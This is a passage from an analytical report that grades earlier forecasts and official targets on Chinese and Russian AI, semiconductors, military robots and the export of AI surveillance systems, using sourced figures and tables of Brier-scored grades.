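Chinese officials announced that the country had passed the 2030 goal before they had agreed on what counted toward it. China Daily reported in August 2026 that CAICT was still leading the drafting of standards to define the AI sector and identify AI companies. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a conference paper from June, proposes a definition that includes "intelligent terminals" and describes pilot calculations in the provinces.

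### More precise targets from the ministry

In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan to carry out the AIDP. The plan set much more precise targets for 2020, listed in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Face-recognition systems were to identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex moving scenes. Speech recognition in Chinese was to be 96 percent accurate on average, and translation between Chinese and English more than 85 percent accurate.

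These numbers are of limited use because the plan named no tests. A speech system can score 96 percent on clear recordings but far less in a noisy restaurant. The medical target is also confusing. Diagnostic systems were supposed to detect more than 95 percent of common diseases and have a false negative rate below 1 percent. A false negative is a missed case, so on the obvious reading, a system that meets the second condition detects over 99 percent of cases, which makes the first condition redundant.

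China's target for chips was a data-centre chip that could perform 128 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, and more than one trillion per second for each watt. Huawei's Ascend 910, released in August 2019, beat the speed target with 256 trillion but missed the efficiency target, because it used up to 310 watts and so performed about 0.83 trillion per watt. TSMC made the chip in Taiwan, and American sanctions ended that supply in September 2020, so meeting the speed target did not give China a secure source of chips.

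### Schmidt's three dates

At the CNAS conference on 1 November 2017, Eric Schmidt presented the AIDP's targets as a forecast, which became the best known of the period. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* quotes him as saying that the Chinese "will have caught up" by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025, and would dominate the industries of AI by 2030.

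Schmidt was restating China's plan. *Google Exec*, Military.com's account of the speech, includes his next words, "The government said that", which Defense One leaves out. But he seems to have believed the timetable, because he also told the audience to trust him that the Chinese were good. China planned only to lead in some technologies by 2025, whereas Schmidt said it would be ahead of the United States in general.

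The timetable contradicts Schmidt's assumption at the same event that the American lead would last five years, until November 2022. Defense One reports both statements, but its headline includes only the more alarming one. The article also quotes him as expecting China to catch up "extremely quickly" after those five years.

Whether Schmidt's dates were right depends on the measure. He was talking about national power and the control of industries, which depend on what AI systems can do, so the best test is the capability of the leading models. Both dates were wrong by this test. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and no Chinese developer had a comparable language model until 2021. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese public models were still months behind. Both dates were right if the measure is highly cited research papers, because China was already ahead in Elsevier's count by 2020. The conversion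 table assigns 0.95 to Schmidt's "will", so his Brier score for the two dates is 0.90 on models and less than 0.01 on papers.

His less famous assumption, that the American lead would last until November 2022, proved more accurate. At the end of that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Chinese companies could not immediately match. Over the next few years they closed much of the gap, but not all of it.

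### Chips and Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council issued in May 2015, is the usual source for the claim that China would make 40 percent of its own chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The plan applies these percentages to "core basic components and key basic materials" in general. Foreign commentators narrowed them to chips, the component they were worried about.

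China missed the target for chips by a wide margin. The market research company IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent, by value, of the chips China bought in 2020. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 percent, and foreign companies with plants in China, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, made most of the rest of that 16 percent. TechInsights, which took over IC Insights, put the share made in China at about 23 percent in 2023. That share would have had to triple in two years to reach the target.

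In early 2019, IC Insights made its own forecast that the share would rise from about 15 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, which was slightly too low. Extending the recent trend would have given a far more accurate forecast than trusting the target.

### Thirty percent robots

The Russian claim that robots would make up 30 percent of the country's combat power by 2025 probably comes from a Defence Ministry programme on military robotics. Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) quotes a deputy defence minister, Pavel Popov, who told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the ministry had approved the programme that year. He also said military scientists had developed a concept for using robots.

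The 30% figure had appeared in English by January 2016. The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a blog post, describes it as the goal of a programme that Russia's Military Industrial Committee had approved. The text appears to come from an article by Tamir Eshel published a few days earlier on the trade site Defense Update. A year later, *Metal Warriors* (2017), a report on a military robotics conference in Russia, attributes the figure to the ministry's concept but applies it to the share of robots in all military equipment rather than to combat power.

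American policy reports then repeated different versions of the figure. The 2017 Harvard study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, kept "combat power" but gave the date as 2030. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 briefing gave the target as 30 percent of equipment by 2025 and attributed it to a 2008 defence modernisation agenda. A reader who found the figure in several places might have taken this for confirmation, although the reports differed on what Russia was counting, the deadline, and the plan that set the target.

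The Russian weekly *Military-Industrial Courier*, as Army Recognition relayed it, gave the same number as an American goal, writing that robotic systems would make up 30 percent of US ground forces by 2025. Congress had set a similar goal in 2000, that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The United States missed that goal completely despite having far more money than Russia, which ought to have made people doubt the Russian target.

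Whether Russia met the target depends on how one counts small drones. Russian forces received only several hundred ground robots in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* reports that the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, planned ten times as many for 2025. Even several thousand would be a small part of an army with thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, and many trucks. If equipment means vehicles, aircraft and ships that an army expects to keep, Russia missed the target by a long way.

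But Russia also uses huge numbers of single-use drones. Vladimir Putin said Russian industry had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. If each one counts as a piece of equipment, unmanned systems are well over 30 percent of the total. Belousov spoke of "up to 80 percent of fire missions" in September 2025, in remarks on the growing use of unmanned systems in Ukraine, according to China Daily (2025). A Ukrainian intelligence official, however, said the same month that Russia wanted to raise the unmanned share on the battlefield to 40 percent in future, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output* (2025). Neither official explained how he had calculated the share.

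The stricter reading better matches what people expected in 2017, when Russian companies were showing off robotic combat vehicles and nobody was proposing to count disposable quadcopters. The change that did come was due more to the war than to the 2014 programme. Bondar (2026) credits private drone schools in particular, because they could change their courses quickly and pass operators' complaints straight to engineers, which state training centres could not do. Most of these drones also had a human pilot, and the target had always included remotely controlled machines, so even a generous grade would be little evidence about Russia's progress in AI.

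### Russia's strategy of October 2019

Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. It had deadlines in 2024 and 2030 but almost no numerical targets. By 2024 Russian researchers were to publish more papers, receive more citations and register more inventions. The strategy set no minimum increase for these, so any growth would have counted as progress. By 2030 Russia was to have ended its shortage of AI specialists.

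The government added numerical targets when it revised the strategy in February 2024. Annual sales of AI services were to grow from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion in 2030, and the number of AI graduates was to grow from about 3,000 to 15,500 a year. The share of citizens who trust AI was to rise from 55 to 80 percent. Total supercomputing power was to grow from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, which is a billion billion calculations per second.

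The number of chips needed to meet the computing target depends on the precision of the calculations. One exaflop takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, but about 15,000 at the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing. All of these goals are for 2030 and were written too late to count as forecasts from 2017–2019, but they show what the original strategy could have contained.

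### Why China met some targets and missed others

China fell far short of its 70 percent chip target even though its main state semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Chip factories needed foreign machines that they could not always buy, particularly after the export controls. The AI industry target was easier because China already had huge phone, computer and car industries, and statisticians could count more of their sales toward it as their products acquired AI features.

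How the targets were defined also mattered. China could meet the industry goal whatever other countries did, and institutes under the ministry responsible for the industry measured progress toward it. Chip self-sufficiency is a share of demand, so it gets harder to raise as China buys more chips. Outside analysts can also estimate it. Schmidt's version was even harder to meet because it required China to improve faster than the United States.

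Research on earlier plans gives no single base rate. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* checked more than 260 goals associated with Made in China 2025 and found that China had met over 86 percent. The same year, Bloomberg researchers looked at 13 key technologies and judged that China was a global leader in five, or 38 percent, and catching up in seven. The two results are compatible because the first measures China against its own goals and the second against foreign competitors. Using 86 percent as the chance that China would overtake the United States would repeat Schmidt's mistake.

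Perfect records of meeting targets also deserve some distrust, because Changjiang Lyu and colleagues found in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (2018) that Chinese local governments reported growth exactly at or just above their targets suspiciously often. Spending on research and development is a better test of planning because it has an international definition. In 2006 China set a target of raising it to 2.5 percent of GDP by 2020, and it reached 2.4 percent, so a forecaster who had used the target as an estimate would have been nearly right.

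### Grades for the targets and Schmidt's forecasts

All of these grades are new. Only Schmidt's statements are forecasts. The table includes the official targets for comparison but lists no probabilities for them, because a government that sets a goal has not said how likely it is to meet it.

| Claim or target | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDP: core industry over 150 billion yuan by 2020 | – | Official figures | Right on CAICT's count; late on the ministry's |
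| AIDP: some technologies world-leading by 2025 | – | China leads in at least two AI technologies | Right, but by the plan's own account already true in 2017 |
| AIDP: core industry over 400 billion yuan by 2025 | – | CAICT's figure, with or without applications | Right |
| AIDP: core industry over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | – | CAICT's figure, with applications | Right, five years early; not yet due if applications are left out |
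| AIDP: the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | – | Home country of most major advances in 2030 | Not yet due |
| Schmidt, 2017: China catches up by 2020 | 0.95 | Best models in December 2020 | Wrong; right on highly cited papers |
| Schmidt, 2017: China is better by 2025 | 0.95 | Best public models in December 2025 | Wrong; right on highly cited papers |
| Schmidt, 2017: China dominates the AI industries by 2030 | 0.95 | Market shares and best models in 2030 | Not yet due |
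| Schmidt, 2017: the American lead lasts five more years | – | Best models in November 2022 | Right |
| Schmidt, 2017: China then catches up extremely quickly | – | Best public models in December 2026 | Partly right; the gap shrank to months |
| Made in China 2025, as usually cited: 40% of chips made at home by 2020 and 70% by 2025 | – | Value of chips made in China as a share of those it buys | Wrong on both dates |
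| Russia: 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025 | – | Share of unmanned vehicles, aircraft and ships, without single-use drones | Wrong; right if every drone counts |
| Russia: 30% of combat power robotic, by 2025 or 2030 | – | None; combat power has no agreed unit | Not gradable |
| Russia's 2019 strategy: more papers, citations and inventions by 2024 | – | None; the strategy gave no amounts | Not gradable |
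| Russia's 2019 strategy: no shortage of AI specialists by 2030 | – | Unfilled AI jobs in 2030 | Not yet due |

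## Forecasts that Russia would stay behind in civilian AI

In 2018 two American analysts described Russia as far behind the United States and China in AI, and neither predicted that it would catch up. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA, wrote the chapter on Russia in the volume by Ahmed and colleagues. Alina Polyakova was more pessimistic in *Weapons of the weak*, which Brookings published that November.

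### Why they expected a lag

Polyakova started from the size of Russia's economy, which produced less than 2 percent of the world's GDP, compared with 24 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. She put the Russian government's spending on AI research at about $12.5 million a year, while the US Defense Department alone was spending $7.4 billion on unclassified research into AI and related fields.

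She blamed corruption, weak courts and oppressive regulation for the shortage of private investment and start-ups. No Russian city was among the world's top 20 AI hubs in 2018, and Skolkovo, the Kremlin's attempt at a Silicon Valley, had fizzled out. Bendett added that Russian developers had little access to venture capital or stock-market listings, so they often lacked the money to finish their projects.

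Both analysts thought Russia had talented people. Bendett pointed to its strong scientific education and to the Moscow company NtechLab, whose face-recognition program won a world contest in 2015. But Polyakova noted that many skilled workers had already left for better pay, and she expected a shrinking population to worsen the shortage.

CSET's *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018* describes Russian research as predominantly state-led and state-funded. Bendett found that most of the visible AI activity came from the government, especially the Defence Ministry. Officials were trying to connect their institutes with private companies. Bendett thought the infrastructure for AI would likely emerge within the military-industrial community, but wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether this top-down method would work.

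Polyakova was the more confident of the two. She wrote that Russia "will be unable to match China on government investment" or compete with American companies on innovation. By contrast, Bendett's earlier article, *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018), ends by suggesting that the government "just might achieve" the breakthroughs it wanted. He also became slightly more optimistic over time. He called Russian private-sector AI "tiny" next to the American and Chinese efforts in the 2018 volume, but "relatively small" in the 2019 book edition, edited by Wright. The later edition also mentions public discussion of investing about 90 billion roubles, or $1.3–1.4 billion.

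### Where the $12.5 million came from

Polyakova's figure for government research was wrong. It came from a 2017 study by two Russian companies, TAdviser and Infosystems Jet, which estimated the Russian market for AI products. Russoft's *Russia’s AI market may grow 40 times within three years, analysts believe* (2017) gives the estimate as $12 million. In an April 2018 article, Bendett called the same sum, 700 million roubles, Russia's annual domestic investment in AI. Polyakova cited that article but described the money as government spending on research. By December Bendett was calling it the size of the market again.

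The study's own estimate of government research spending was about $390 million between 2007 and 2017. That is $35–39 million a year, roughly three times Polyakova's figure.

She also contrasted the $12.5 million with a Chinese plan to invest $150 billion through 2030. That figure is probably the AIDP's goal for the size of the core AI industry, a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), rather than money anyone had promised to invest.

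Neither mistake changes her conclusion. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, 2021), a Russian survey of the field, estimates that the Russian state spent 8.7 billion roubles on AI from 2018 to 2020, including purchases of AI products. State spending in 2020 was about $40 million, compared with $6 billion in the United States and $14.3 billion in China. The Chinese figure is about 350 times the Russian one, so Russia would be far behind even if the Chinese figure were ten times too high.

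The one precise forecast that Bendett repeated also came from the TAdviser study, which predicted that Russian private-sector AI would grow to 28 billion roubles ($500 million) by 2020. The market would have had to grow fortyfold in three years, more than tripling every year. The study's own survey gave little support for this. Of the companies planning to spend more on AI, about 30 percent expected the market to grow by 15 to 20 percent a year, which would have taken it to 1.2 billion roubles at most.

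The result was somewhere in between. According to the Almanac, the research companies IDC and ABBYY valued the market at $139.3 million in 2019. At IDC's estimated growth rate of 23.5 percent a year, it would have reached about $172 million in 2020, a third of the forecast. The Almanac's own estimate of 291.5 billion roubles is much too broad for this test because it includes the entire revenue of about 480 companies that use AI heavily, such as the bank Tinkoff.

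### Russia in 2020

The Almanac is useful because it describes Russian AI before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia was already behind by then, for most of the reasons Bendett and Polyakova had given. Its AI start-ups raised $84 million in 2020, about 0.2 percent of the world total, and investors sold their stake in only one, for $2.5 million. Russia ranked 36th in the world for AI investment, 23rd for papers at AI conferences and 21st for AI patents. HSE (2021), a digest from a Moscow university, put Russia's share of AI patents at 1.5 percent, compared with almost 40 percent for the United States.

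Russian developers nevertheless ranked first in the world in one comparison of AI skills, but there were too few of them. About 50,000 students a year graduated in subjects related to AI, but the Almanac estimates that only about 2,000 had the training employers needed, and companies were short of at least 5,000 data scientists. Polyakova had predicted a shortage of skilled people, but the shortage had more to do with universities than with the falling population.

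### What the war added

The invasion of Ukraine made the shortage of people much worse. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not returned. Many still worked remotely for Russian employers, and most were not AI researchers, so the loss to AI was smaller than the total. But those who left included some of the best engineers. In 2024 the Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold the Russian business and kept a cloud-computing unit and a self-driving car unit abroad under the name Nebius.

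Chips became a problem that neither analyst had mentioned. Polyakova had counted Western sanctions among the pressures on Russia, but she meant those on banks and defence companies that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In 2022 the United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips, which it could not make itself. *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Russian factories can mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres. Leading manufacturers introduced 90-nanometre processes in about 2004.

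Supercomputer rankings show the effect. In November 2021 a Yandex machine was the 19th fastest in the world, and the five fastest in Russia all belonged to Yandex or to Sber, the country's largest bank. By August 2026 Russia had no machines in the top hundred. The ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, so Russia may have faster ones that are unlisted. However, Anton Frolov, Sber's senior vice-president for generative AI, told an interviewer that access to chips was the main reason for Russia's lag (Фещук 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*).

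The war also gave Russian companies a protected home market, because sanctions drove out Western products. *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini* (VerKo, June 2026) reported that Yandex's assistant Alice AI and Sber's GigaChat were ahead of their American and Chinese rivals among Russian users. According to 虎嗅网, Yandex's browser, which includes Alice AI, has 71 million monthly users and made the global top ten in a 2026 ranking of mobile AI apps by the American investment company a16z. That is a much better position than Russia holds in computing, but it reflects how many people use the product, not how good the underlying model is.

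### A year behind, by Sber's estimate

Frolov estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and about 12 months behind the best American ones. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, also estimated the gap with China at about half a year and thought it might persist, according to Life.ru's *Греф* (2026). Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that conditions were very difficult, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

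These numbers are consistent with each other, since the best Chinese public models were four to seven months behind American ones in the first half of 2026. But the numbers come from companies that sell the models. CNAS (2024) warns of a significant gap between Russian statements about military capabilities and what the forces can do, and Russian companies also have reasons to exaggerate. In Yandex's own tests, for instance, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched leading commercial models on more than 60 percent of tasks specific to Russian, a narrow and favourable choice of tasks. The admission that Russia is behind is therefore more believable than the claim that it is only a year behind.

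One rough check is how much computation Russian developers use. In September 2026 Yandex released an open-weight model, Alice AI Foundation LLM. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of the state outlet Sputnik, gives its size as 80 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. The model uses only 3 billion of them at a time, and it learned from 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token:

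6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

Training DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 12 times as many operations as training Yandex's model, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 60 times as many. Yandex may have had other reasons for its design, since a model that uses only a small part of itself at a time is also cheaper to run, and newer training methods get more out of each operation. Still, a company with plenty of chips would probably have trained its foundation model for longer.

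Russian developers have partly made up for this by using Chinese models. Yandex trained its 2025 model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, starting from the published weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex says its September 2026 model contains no foreign components. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that many Russian businesses use the Chinese models, which are cheap and run on computers inside Russia. The government, meanwhile, wants a "sovereign" Russian industry.

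Open-weight models and published methods probably explain why Russia is not further behind. Someone who knew in 2018 that China would spend 350 times as much as Russia, and that Russia would then lose its supply of chips, might have expected a gap of many years. Frolov even presents the delay as an advantage, because it lets Russian developers spend much less.

### Was it an informative forecast?

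It was easy to forecast that Russia would lag in civilian AI. Anyone could have done so from GDP figures alone, or by assuming that a country far behind in 2018 would still be behind in 2026.

Forecasters measure this with a skill score, which compares a Brier score with that of a simple rule:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / rule's Brier score)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecast did no better than the rule it is compared with. Polyakova's "will" converts to a probability of 0.95, so her Brier score is 0.0025 if Russia lagged. Her skill is 0.99 compared with a coin toss, which has a Brier score of 0.25, and zero compared with the rule that laggards stay behind, given the same 95 percent confidence.

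The forecast was still worth making because some observers guessed that Putin was hinting at secret breakthroughs when he said that the leader in AI would rule the world. Bendett corrected them with public statistics.

The analysts' reasoning is easier to judge where it predicted something that the size of Russia's economy did not. Russia had nearly 2 percent of the world economy and might have had a similar share of the investment in AI start-ups, but in 2020 it had about 0.2 percent. The poor business climate, which both analysts had stressed well before the war, is a plausible reason. Bendett's forecast about military-industrial infrastructure was also informative, because it could easily have been wrong. It did turn out to be wrong, as Yandex, a private company, and Sber, a state-controlled commercial bank, built Russia's largest known AI computers and its main language models.

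Neither analyst forecast how far behind Russia would be, in months or in test scores, though that would have been the most useful forecast to readers.

### Grades for the Russian forecasts

All of these grades are new. Polyakova's first three claims nearly amount to one, so they should count as a single success.

| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyakova, 2018: Russia will be unable to match China on government investment | 0.95 | State spending on AI | Right |
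| Polyakova, 2018: Russia will be unable to compete with the United States on private innovation | 0.95 | Best public models in December 2026 | Right |
| Polyakova, 2018: Russia will not be the driver or innovator of new AI technologies | 0.05 that it is | A Russian developer leads in a major type of AI by December 2026 | Right |
| Polyakova, 2018: population decline will likely cause shortages of highly skilled workers | 0.75 | Unfilled specialist jobs, and their cause | Partly right; the shortage came, mainly for other reasons |
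| Bendett, 2018: Russia is far behind China and the United States but progressing | – | Conditions in 2018 | Right |
| TAdviser and Infosystems Jet, repeated by Bendett, 2018: Russian private-sector AI reaches 28 billion roubles by 2020 | – | IDC's market estimate, extended to 2020 | Wrong |
| Bendett, 2018: Russian private investment will still be a fraction of the world total in 2020 | 0.95 | Share of investment in AI start-ups | Right |
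| Bendett, 2018: the infrastructure for AI will likely emerge within the military-industrial community | 0.75 | Owners of the largest known AI computers and developers of the main models | Wrong |
| Bendett, 2018: the government just might achieve AI breakthroughs | – | None | Not gradable ("might") |

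## Forecasts of surveillance exports drawn from lists of contracts

Few governments announce what they buy to watch their own citizens, and customs statistics have no category for AI, so in 2018 and 2019 researchers compiled lists of buyers from news reports, company publicity and official websites. They mostly described the situation at the time. They made few forecasts, mostly that the lists would grow.

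### How the researchers compiled the lists

The first count, Freedom House's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz 2018), found Chinese companies such as Hikvision, Yitu and CloudWalk supplying AI and face-recognition systems in 18 of 65 countries. More than 70 analysts had answered 21 questions about each country, covering June 2017 to May 2018. The total of 18 is easy to confuse with two others in the report, the 36 countries whose officials or media staff had attended Chinese training on managing information and the 38 or more that had Chinese internet or mobile equipment.

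Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. He counted smart-city or safe-city platforms linked to public security (56 countries), face recognition (64), and smart policing, which is software that analyses large amounts of data to direct police or predict crime (52). He left out cloud computing, internet-connected devices and automated passport gates, because they can support surveillance but have other purposes.

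Feldstein listed a country if it had at least one documented system. He accepted blogs and minor websites only if several sources agreed, and he excluded countries such as Angola, Belarus and Hungary because the evidence was anecdotal. He found Chinese technology in 63 countries, and Huawei's in 50 of them.

Hillman and McCalpin counted 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. Their definition included memoranda of understanding, which usually don't oblige anyone to buy anything. Countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" had 71 percent of the agreements, as did middle-income countries. A country's income therefore seemed to predict a Huawei deal about as well as its politics did.

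Two chapters in the volume by Ahmed and colleagues give examples instead of a count. Valentin Weber wrote about "information controls", which include internet filtering and the training of foreign officials as well as cameras. His examples include a $1.2 billion contract under which a Chinese state company supplied Venezuela with a monitoring system that included 30,000 cameras. Laura Steckman wrote more broadly about Chinese exports of any kind of AI, including tutoring software and ByteDance's news service.

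These lists are not independent of one another. Hillman and McCalpin used Feldstein's index as a source, and the largest later study of the trade started from his bibliography. Even if a country appears on all of them, the evidence may come from a single press release.

### From 18 countries to 47

Feldstein compared his results with Freedom House's. He found Chinese AI surveillance in 47 of the same 65 countries and wrote that the number had risen from 18, which would be an increase of 160 percent in about a year.

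Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between Freedom House's findings and Feldstein's. Freedom House described systems that used AI and face recognition to identify threats to public order, while Feldstein also included Huawei's safe cities. Some of his sources dated back to 2012, so his list included systems already running when Freedom House did its survey.

Huawei's own numbers are no better as a measure of growth. According to Australian researchers whom Feldstein cites, the company reportedly had smart-city technology in 90 countries and 230 cities in 2018, up from 40 countries a year earlier. But in its 2018 annual report, which Greitens quotes, Huawei claimed to have safe-city systems in over 700 cities. The company had a commercial reason to use a broad definition.

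### What happened to the count

Feldstein expected AI surveillance to spread in sub-Saharan Africa because Chinese companies were pushing hard into African markets.

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the world total to 97 of 179 countries, from 75 three years earlier. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the update added a fourth category, social media surveillance, which he found in 38 countries. The number must still have risen under the old definition, because the update lists 78 countries with public face recognition, all of which would have qualified in 2019. The comparable increase is therefore between 3 and 22 countries.

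The 2019 index lists only 12 sub-Saharan countries, and the African forecast would fail only if none of the countries added later were in the region. That is unlikely, though possible if the true increase was close to three. The grade is therefore "right", but by inference, because world totals alone don't settle the forecast.

The forecast was also very safe, because a list like this would probably have grown even if sales had slowed. Researchers add a country when somebody documents a system there, but they have no obvious way of knowing when to remove it, since few newspapers report that a city has stopped using its cameras. Researchers who keep looking also find older systems they missed the first time.

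### Counting deals instead of countries

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected the best evidence on who sold what to whom. They used software to search the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed export deals in 313 of them. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies he named, and of 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. A research assistant checked each deal.

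The resulting list includes 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China had slightly more deals than the United States, 250 compared with 215, but it sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, while the United States sold to 57.

The study also gives some evidence of growth. When Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis using only deals from before 2018, they lost over half of their sample, which means that more than half of the deals from a 14-year period came in its last four years. The disappearance of old press releases from the internet may explain part of this, but the pattern supports the forecasters' expectation better than a list of countries does.

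The average country bought the following number of systems. "Weak democracies" here are countries that hold elections but score below the study's threshold for a full democracy.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

China accounted for about 9 percent of the deals with mature democracies and 26 percent of those with autocracies and weak democracies. Feldstein called a country's political system a poor predictor of whether it would adopt AI surveillance. In his 2019 index, 51 percent of advanced democracies had it, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. The two findings are compatible because democracies are richer and buy more surveillance technology overall, but buy relatively little of it from China.

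Beraja and colleagues also tested whether China simply exports a lot of everything. They looked at whether each country sold any AI surveillance to each other country, and did the same for other advanced technologies such as robotics. Their estimate is a difference between two differences:

(China's AI links − China's other links) − (other exporters' AI links − their other links) ≈ 47 percentage points

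The size of this estimate is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with another result in the study. For exporters other than China, a link in AI was 36 points less likely than a link in another technology, so the formula implies that for China it was about 11 points more likely. But in the study's analysis of Chinese exports alone, AI links were 60 points less likely than other links when the buyer was a mature democracy, and 38 points less likely when it was not.

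The 22-point gap between the two kinds of buyer fits the simple counts better, but it is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 42 points. The same calculation for American exports gives a gap close to zero.

Timing is another clue to what buyers wanted. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year of unusually high unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. The lower estimate is statistically weak. These figures also do not show whether the purchases then changed a country's politics.

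Feldstein suggested that cheap Chinese loans helped sell the systems, particularly in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan. But in the trade data, countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Total aid is a crude measure of the financing for a camera system, so loans may still have decided particular contracts.

### The other sellers

Nearly two-thirds of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies involved neither Chinese nor American sellers. Germany had the second-most smart-city deals, with 124 to China's 158. One of the German deals was with China, where Bosch supplied security systems for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. An Israeli company sold data-analysis tools to Brazil's federal police.

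In Feldstein's 2019 index, American companies were present in 32 countries. IBM was in 11, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. NEC, a Japanese company, was the largest supplier outside China, in 14 countries. British, French and Israeli companies also appear repeatedly, often in the same places as Huawei.

Saudi Arabia bought surveillance technology from companies in several countries. Huawei was helping to build its safe cities, the British arms manufacturer BAE had sold it mass-surveillance systems, and NEC was supplying face-recognition cameras. Thai officials told Feldstein that they deliberately avoided depending on one foreign power. A count of countries with Chinese technology therefore can't show how many would have gone without surveillance if China had sold them nothing.

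American companies may be under-represented in the data because selling to autocracies could embarrass them more than it would Chinese companies. Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons without the United States and got similar results. They also found that three of the 23 American companies in their data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had adopted policies restricting such sales.

### Contracts that bought very little

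A contract shows that a supplier agreed to provide a system, but the system may never work as advertised. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, describes several disappointments. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after 13 years of legal and logistical trouble. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

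Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe-city system covered. Hillman and McCalpin compared this with police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the system was installed. This mismatch is a reason to distrust a seller's account of what its system does, although crime figures don't show whether a government can track its opponents.

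A Thai minister boasted to a technology expert about Phuket's smart city and talked of tracking tourists with wristbands, but according to the expert, the project turned out to be free Wi-Fi. Even in a democracy, it can be hard to find out what a system does. *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep* reports that Privacy International asked the Spanish town of Rivas-Vaciamadrid whether Huawei equipment was analysing video there, and for what purpose, but never received a reply.

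Feldstein's index records only whether a country has AI surveillance, so China and Mauritius each add one to the total. IPVM, a publication that specialises in video surveillance, objects in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that his comparisons between countries obscure how much more surveillance there is in China than in Western democracies. It also found serious errors in his lists of key companies, and Feldstein corrected some entries. The objection about comparisons applies most strongly to his percentages for democracies and autocracies, which encourage readers to compare amounts of surveillance that he didn't measure.

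### Sanctions on the sellers

In October 2019, a month after Feldstein's index appeared, the US government put Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime on its Entity List because of their role in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. American companies then needed a licence to supply them with technology, but the listing did not forbid other countries from buying their products.

Hikvision and Dahua survived the sanctions. In 2022 Feldstein put their combined share of the world surveillance camera market at nearly 40 percent, and wrote that more than 80 countries used Chinese surveillance technology. The pandemic had also helped by creating demand for temperature scanners. The sanctions may have slowed sales or made the products worse, but they did not reverse the spread that the forecasters expected.

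### The Geedge documents

Weber made the boldest forecast in this group, writing that what is seen in security in China today "will be seen globally very soon thereafter". The best evidence on the most distinctive Chinese technology, the Great Firewall (China's national internet filter), came from a leak in September 2025.

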